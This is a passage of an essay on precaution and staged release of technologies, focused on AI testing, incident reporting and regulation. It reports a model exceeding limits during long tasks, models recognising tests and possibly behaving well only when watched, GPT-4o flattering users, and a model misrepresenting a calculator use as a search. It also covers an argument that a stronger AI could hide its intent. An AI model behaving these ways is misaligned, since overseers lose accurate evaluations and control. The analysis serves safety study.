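
### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The classic argument against waiting is in Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book contrasts trial and error, in which people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it, with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky's objection to the second approach, which a reader quoted in the comments on Crawford's draft of *Towards a philosophy of safety*, is that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act cannot act at all.

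Another, less obvious harm comes from old hazards that a new technology would have reduced. If trials become more expensive, people run fewer of them, and those hazards persist. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year. If testing took two more years, 20,000 people the drug would have saved would die, but nobody could say which patients they were.

Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. The alternative is anticipation, which he described as "a mode of control by a central mind", according to the essay *Carrying the Fire*. The central mind may guess wrong, and money it spends guarding against one danger can't be spent on the danger that arrives. Wildavsky accepted that trials can cause harm, but he held that every safety measure trades one danger for another.

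Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) asked in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, whether it refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He thought it did not, because accidents only show that risk is part of life. The accident later fit his argument, since it caused no immediate deaths and led to better equipment and training. But people could learn from it with so little harm partly because engineers had anticipated such an accident and put the reactor inside a strong containment building, long before any American power station had suffered one.

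### When anticipation wins

Wildavsky argued that anticipation is the better strategy when people can predict a danger reliably and know what to do about it. Both conditions hold for cholera in drinking water, so a city should treat its water without waiting for an outbreak. When either condition failed, he leaned towards resilience.

He also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. People in that situation would need to anticipate any difficulty they could not recover from.

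These conditions can conflict. An unprecedented disaster may be impossible to recover from, which favours anticipation, and hard to predict, which favours resilience. Crawford's exception for existential risks concerns such cases. He added that the worse the risk, the more analysis and planning people need beforehand. He is right that people can't use trial and error in these cases, but the danger is still hard to predict.

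Crawford suggests that a ban on research should be either narrow or temporary. A narrow ban might cover experiments that make germs more dangerous and have only minor benefits. A temporary ban would last until scientists had worked out safety procedures, as they did at Asilomar. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria is a narrow one.

### Who has to prove what

Many versions of the precautionary principle have appeared in international treaties since the 1980s. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017), they share the idea that if an activity could lead to a catastrophe for human health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it even before science has fully established cause and effect.

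The weak form of the precautionary principle is only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Few people object to this form. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a technology, and forbids the release until they have shown that it is safe. This comes close to allowing trials only when errors have been ruled out in advance.

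The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including caution. For example, a country that rejects nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, whose smoke kills people. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid the coal too. Sunstein argued that it seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and ignore others. Its defenders could apply it only to new technologies, but that would protect old hazards merely because they are old. Sunstein accepted the weak form and favoured special precautions against catastrophes.

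The reader who recommended Wildavsky to Crawford was Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. His exception for serious harm gives him some common ground with weak precaution. He disagrees with strong precaution mainly about what to do when nobody has good evidence either way. Strong precaution would keep the product off the market, and he would allow its sale.

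Neither default takes account of how people could get the missing evidence. A small calculation shows why that matters.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it also does 60 units of harm in each period. Nobody knows beforehand whether it is harmful, but one period of full use will show whether it is. Benefits and harms in the second period count as much as those in the first.

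If people release the technology now, the expected value of the first period is

10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4

The value of the second period depends on whether they can undo the release. Suppose first that withdrawing the technology ends the harm. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless and they keep the benefit of 10. Otherwise they withdraw it and get nothing. The total is

4 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 13

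Now suppose that the harm continues whatever anyone does. People may as well keep using the technology, so in the bad case they get 10 − 60 = −50 in the second period:

4 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 8

If they wait for one period instead, they get nothing in the first. A study that reveals the truth lets them release the technology only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth

0 + (0.9 × 10) = 9

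If the study reveals nothing, they face the original gamble with only one period left:

0 + 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4

| Decision | If withdrawal ends the harm | If the harm persists |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 13 | 8 |
| Wait, and the study reveals the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and the study reveals nothing | 4 | 4 |

The chance and size of the harm are the same throughout the table, yet the best decision changes. Waiting is the better choice only if the harm would persist and the study would reveal it. So before arguing whether a technology is too risky to release, people should ask whether they could undo the release and what they would learn by waiting.

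Real studies fall between revealing everything and revealing nothing. If a study has probability q of detecting an existing harm, waiting is worth 4 + 5q. With persistent harm, waiting is better than releasing now only if q is above 80%.

This is a demanding standard because waiting uses up half of the technology's life. If the technology would last ten periods, releasing it now would be worth 40 with persistent harm, and waiting one period for a perfect study would be worth 81. Even a study with a 1 in 10 chance of detecting the harm would then narrowly justify the wait, at 40.5. If the harm would end on withdrawal, releasing now would still be better, at 85 compared with 81.

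### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible decisions need this kind of treatment. A typical case is a plan to flood a wild valley for a reservoir. If people leave the valley alone this year, they can still flood it next year, but once they flood it, they can't restore it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

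In the two-period example with persistent harm, someone who forgot that a study was under way would value waiting at 4 and release at 8, and so would release the technology. Counting the study raises the value of waiting to 9. This increase of 5 is the option value, which comes from a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 50. The option value is zero if the study yields no information or if nobody would act on it.

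Waiting can also close off choices. A patient who dies while regulators study a drug cannot take it later. The calculation above leaves out such losses, and including them would make waiting less attractive.

### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI and reached conflicting conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that adoption should be gradual and possibly very slow. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that the need to learn about harms is often a reason to adopt AI faster.

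Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which every industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. That confidence grows at the same rate however many industries have adopted the technology, so early adopters take a risk without helping anyone learn faster. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

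In one numerical example, a new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

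A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. For industries where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies more adoption.

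Another reason for the long delay is that they assume the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the earliest adopters would gain almost nothing. In their equations, the first industries should adopt after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. If the new technology started out more than 25% better, some industries should adopt it immediately, though full adoption in the slower case could still take more than 30 years.

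Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so nobody learns anything until someone uses it. The two-period example above is a simple version of his model.

Suppose the chance of harm in that example is 20% and withdrawal ends it. The first period is then worth 10 − 12 = −2, so releasing the technology looks like a mistake. But there is an 80% chance of discovering that it is harmless and gaining 10 in the second period, so the total is 6. Never releasing it is worth nothing. Accepting a loss in order to learn makes sense here as long as the chance of harm is below about 29%. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would put the limit at 40%.)

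Irreversible harm makes the choice less extreme. At an 18% chance of persistent harm, releasing the technology to everyone is worth −1.6, while releasing it first to 46% of users, and to the rest if no harm appears, is worth about 1.1. Gans compares what people should do in the first period with what they would do if they could not learn. In the table, optimists are people who expect a period of use to bring more benefit than harm.

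| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| By study without use | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

Gans points out that the two papers disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave this for future work.

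Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Gans thinks study before release works well for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response. A short test of a social media algorithm, for instance, may miss harms that appear only once everyone uses it. He mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, so his paper gives only weak support for releasing quickly where a first mistake could be irreversible. He also assumes that full use reveals the harm within one period. The harm from asbestos took longer to appear, so using more of it in 1900 would mostly have meant more victims later.

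His link between the size of a release and the chance of a warning also matters for staged release. The earlier example had a 10% chance of persistent harm. If the technology goes to a tenth of users first, and that release has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, the plan is worth 4.85, much less than releasing to everyone at once. If the small release is certain to reveal the harm, the plan is worth 8.9, nearly as much as a perfect study. A drug trial can be nearly certain to reveal a common side effect, but not a rare one.

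### Setting a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. People learn about a technology by using more of it and as time passes. A firm decides how fast to expand and cannot reverse an expansion. It may know more than the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much if the technology succeeds.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a reckless firm while leaving a firm with private reasons for worry free to go slower. Under somewhat narrower assumptions, it is also the only policy that gives the same worst-case protection and that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

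The proof doesn't determine what the limit should be, so the regulator has to set it from its own estimates of benefit and harm, which may be poor. A limit can also give people time to develop protections, which could justify going slowly even if people learned nothing by waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman also expect firms to move too fast, because a firm pays for only part of the damage it causes. As one remedy, they suggest letting industries with little potential for harm use the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones wait until a disaster looks unlikely. Gans recommends supporting several different designs, because discovering a harm is less useful if there is nothing to switch to. Supporting several designs would also help with Collingridge's dilemma.

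### Counting false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alleged cases of governments restricting something harmless and judged that only four were real false alarms. They collected the cases from published work and interviews with experts to test critics' claim that precaution leads governments to restrict many things that were never dangerous.

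According to Cambridge Network, a British business association, three of the four false alarms were the belief that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer in people, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu in the United States. The fourth concerned a disease of maize. The swine flu campaign shows that a false alarm can hurt people. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disease in roughly one in 100,000 of them.

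Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this is not the share of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, because Hansen and colleagues started with cases that somebody had already called a false alarm. Their list leaves out precautions that nobody complained about, many of which may have been sensible, and products that companies never developed because they expected a regulator to refuse them.

The classification is disputed too. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that about a third of the cases involved a real risk and another third were still undecided. If every undecided case proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to nearly 40%. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria to classify highly uncertain risks as "real". Cambridge Network notes that the undecided cases included the MMR vaccine,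 although large studies had by then found no link between it and autism. Although the study is good evidence that critics often cite bad examples, it gives little reason to think false alarms are rare.

Famous failures to act are not a representative sample either. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the European Environment Agency's collection, which includes asbestos, are ones where people ignored early warnings. A collection meant to draw lessons from acting too late would be expected to contain mostly such cases.

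Even an accurate count would not settle how cautious to be, because delaying a harmless technology and releasing a harmful one do different amounts of damage. In the worked example, the technology has a nine in ten chance of being harmless, so a delay would usually look like a false alarm afterwards. Delay is still the right decision if the harm is persistent and the study is good.

### The evidence dilemma

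*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI also warned that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the second.

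Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Governments may also learn less from waiting than they hope. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular answer, and that tests before release often fail to predict how it will behave in use. Developers keep much of what they know about training and safety problems to themselves. A major law usually takes years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month, so the evidence behind the law may describe models that people no longer use. A developer that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

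If nobody did any of this research during a pause, the outcome would resemble the bottom row of the worked example's table, where waiting means losing a period of benefits and learning nothing. Governments can make waiting more informative by requiring developers to test their models, disclose the results and report incidents. These requirements would also help governments learn from models already in use. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures to produce such evidence, but that it is too early to tell how useful the measures will be.

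## Testing and releasing AI systems in stages

Developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of text and other data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what it does after training. Tests before release show them some of this but miss things, so developers often compromise by releasing the model in stages.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. That reasoning depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

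OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that could change the world. If progress happens that way, people can learn little about the powerful system from today's systems, and the most a company can do is practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. If so, the current system is the best available guide to the next, and releasing it helps make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

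The argument resembles Downer's explanation of airline safety, that lessons carry over because each airliner is much like the last. But AI models change faster than airliners. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He also said that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and people disagree about whether they apply to much more powerful systems.

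OpenAI gave its text generator GPT-2 as an example of its old thinking, because it had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later led the company's policy research, objected. He said that the release was an early case of iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. The dates support him, since OpenAI published a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and shared what it had learned along the way.

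Brundage also thought the post made concerns look alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. This is partly a complaint about emphasis, since OpenAI also says it may restrict a risky model to secure settings or trusted users. But he has a point about GPT-2. When a cautious release ends without harm, critics can always call the caution unnecessary, and a company that accepts this reasoning each time will gradually stop being cautious.

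GPT-3 provides better evidence than GPT-2 for learning from use. OpenAI began giving developers access to it in June 2020, and *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., OpenAI, 2022) describes what followed. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model, often for other purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. OpenAI could learn this safely because it ran the model on its own computers, where it could watch for misuse and cut off access, and because spam is a survivable harm.

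### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Before release, developers test a model on sets of hundreds or thousands of questions. The most popular models answer billions of questions a day. By the rule of three, if a model answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous answer, its rate of dangerous answers is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a billion questions a day, that could mean up to 3 million dangerous answers.

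*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same questions. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, another large AI developer. Their method works because a model's answers are partly random. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. An ordinary test would record only a refusal, but the researchers measured the chance that each question would produce the dangerous answer. For a specific answer, they could calculate this chance directly, because a model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text.

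They then used extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst one is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that this happens in a regular way. If p is the chance of a dangerous answer to the worst of n questions, then

−log p ≈ C ÷ n^k

where C and k are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous questions in a test and used the formula to forecast p for a larger number.

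With logarithms to base 10, −log p is simply the number of zeros in the odds, so it is 4 when p is 1 in 10,000. The formula means that each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the number of zeros by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one half:

| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one works | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100,000,000 | 8 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
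| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | 1 |

A developer who had seen nothing but refusals in 1,000 answers would therefore have reason to fix the model before 100,000 people used it.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers went from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, though mainly where the chance was tiny.

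These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, and forecasting for billions of questions would require extrapolating much further. The test questions also came from the same source as the later ones, while a real attacker who fails will try something different. And the method works only for dangers that somebody has already thought to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

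Real users ask things that testers don't think of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) address this by reusing conversations that people had with an older model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then counted the bad replies. This gives OpenAI a forecast of how often the new model will reply badly, which it can check after release.

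When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. One of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only banned content, such as sexual material. For that kind of misbehaviour, replaying conversations was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test. Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

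The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error arose mostly because the test setup did not match the real product. The method is also poor at detecting rare, catastrophic failures. If such a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

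### A laboratory trial of AI help

Some risks depend on what people can do with a model's answers. Developers worry that AI could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. The best models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but that doesn't show that a novice could follow the models' advice in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

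This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their best estimate from all the tasks combined was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI probably gave these novices modest help at most.

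That reading applies to the models of mid-2025. OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A finding that AI gives novices little help becomes outdated sooner than a finding that it helps them greatly, because better models might help more but would presumably not help less. A developer that relies on such a trial needs to decide in advance how much its models can improve before it must run a new trial.

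### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The test readings were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. AI tests have a similar problem, although a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found an even larger difference using a mixture of public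 tests and OpenAI's private ones. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is under observation, or badly because nothing in the test is real. The first possibility is the more worrying one for safety. Suppose that an unsafe model would misbehave in half of a developer's tests if it couldn't recognise them. Its chance of passing ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence of safety. Now suppose that it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. Its chance of passing each test is

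0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

and its chance of passing all ten is 60%. The developer would need about 135 tests to get back to 1 in 1,000. If all the tests share a telltale format, even that won't help, because the model may recognise every one. The format is then a common cause that disables all the tests at once.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, points out that a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested matters most for tests of what it would choose to do. A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, but it can't fake success at a task it is unable to do.

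According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, meaning whether it would act as its developers intend, because the model so often said that it was in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models not to misbehave covertly. The trained models misbehaved covertly less often in tests, but the training also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

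Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models with publicly available weights, argues that researchers should say which kind of awareness they mean. So a high score for recognising tests does not prove that a model's good results are false, but the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

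The simplest check is to count how often a model mentions being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a new model, Beam, and finds similar rates in most of its safety tests and in real use. It notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model acted as though it recognised a test, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

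More realistic tests are a better remedy. When Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 by replaying real conversations, it showed signs of recognising a test at a rate much closer to the rate in real use. Researchers can also alter a model's internal workings during a test. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered it so that it behaved as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually lack the access this requires.

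A deeper criticism is that developers rely too much on tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that the argument for an AI system's safety is often just that nobody found a problem before release. Aircraft engineers test too, but they can also point to decisions throughout the design that reduce the chance of harm. Kroll and colleagues add that a model's good scores do not show that the larger system of software and people around it is safe. Both criticisms are fair, but AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so they can't yet do everything an aircraft designer can. They can still carefully design the system around the model, including who may use it, who monitors it, and how quickly someone can stop it.

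### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

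OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

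The trial with a small group was a staged release, and it failed because of what it measured. People like flattery, so the harmful behaviour probably raised the score. Running the same trial for longer, or with ten times as many users, would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. BP made a similar mistake when it judged the danger of explosions by counting minor injuries. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the test results are good.

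OpenAI could undo the update within days because it ran the model on its own computers. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short mistake reached a huge number of people. Nobody knows how many of them took bad advice because of it.

### Pausing a model during internal use

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of its own staff a new model that could work by itself for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that, while pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes went beyond limits that people had set. The company's existing tests had not revealed this, and tests designed for shorter tasks are likely to miss such behaviour.

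OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. Staff found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so they trained the new model to retain them better. Earlier safeguards had mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. So the company built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it and alert the user.

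Staff then recreated a few of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious breach after several weeks.

This is the cycle of use, detection, diagnosis and repair that took decades for steam boilers. It worked here because few people had access, somebody was monitoring the system, and the company was willing to stop. But the only account comes from OpenAI, which gives no failure rates. Tests built from past incidents are also best at catching the same incidents again. The maker of the Therac-25, for example, corrected one fault after another but still missed the next one.

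Using a model internally is already a form of release, because staff rely on it for real work and its actions can have real consequences. At least one of the unwanted actions affected people outside OpenAI. A company that waits until just before the public launch to test a model may therefore be testing too late.

Models that can edit files and send requests over a network are hard to test before internal use, because connecting them to live systems may cause the damage testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate those systems instead. To make the imitation realistic, they gave it the original code and records of how the real systems had responded. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the imitating model didn't have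 the code and records, the third model made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

### Incident databases and mandatory reporting

OpenAI chose to publish both accounts. If a company keeps such an incident secret, its competitors may repeat the mistake, as TWA's pilots did after not hearing about United's near miss.

Several public databases are meant to spread these lessons. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, lets anyone submit a report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. They help show what kinds of harm have happened, but not how often. A rise in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Near misses inside a company seldom reach the news.

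Governments can fill some of these gaps by making companies report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful models. According to the National Law Review, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a web page of the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

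California's law defines an incident narrowly. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists these three. Two involve death or injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

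A repeat of the GPT-4o update would probably not count unless it led to something far worse. An incident like the one with the long-running model would count only if it met the fourth definition. Reporting most near misses therefore remains voluntary, although these are the events that pilots' confidential reports reveal best.

The state will publish its first annual summary in 2027. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, notes that it will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved. Anonymity may encourage candour, as it does in aviation, but a business using one of those models won't be able to tell from the summary whether it needs to act.

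The European Union has two sets of rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the European Commission has issued a standard form for doing so. The second set covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Companies were due to start reporting serious incidents with these systems to national authorities in August 2026.

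In July 2026 the EU postponed that duty along with most other rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. One reason for the delay was that many governments were not ready. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed the required authorities by June 2026, so much of the EU would have had no one to receive the reports.

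## Whether failures of weaker AI can teach enough about stronger AI

Incident reports and staged releases make later AI models safer only if the lessons from one model hold for the next. These lessons often hold for harms such as spam and flattery. People disagree much more about whether they hold for AI that could take power away from humanity, because nobody could correct that failure afterwards.

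### The critical-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It extends Bostrom's claim that trial and error cannot deal with existential risks. In simplified form, it runs:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to kill or disempower everyone if they try.
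2. If they try and succeed, people will not get a second attempt at making them safe.
3. People must therefore learn how to make such systems safe by working with weaker ones, whose failures are survivable.
4. The stronger systems will differ from the weaker ones, so methods that worked before may stop working.
5. A safety method may therefore fail for the first time when nobody can recover from the failure.

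Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Some difference is unavoidable, because researchers can safely experiment only on AI that could not take over, and an AI that reasons well may know whether it could. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A patient thief would pay back the ten dollars too. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

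### Two space probes and a line of forts

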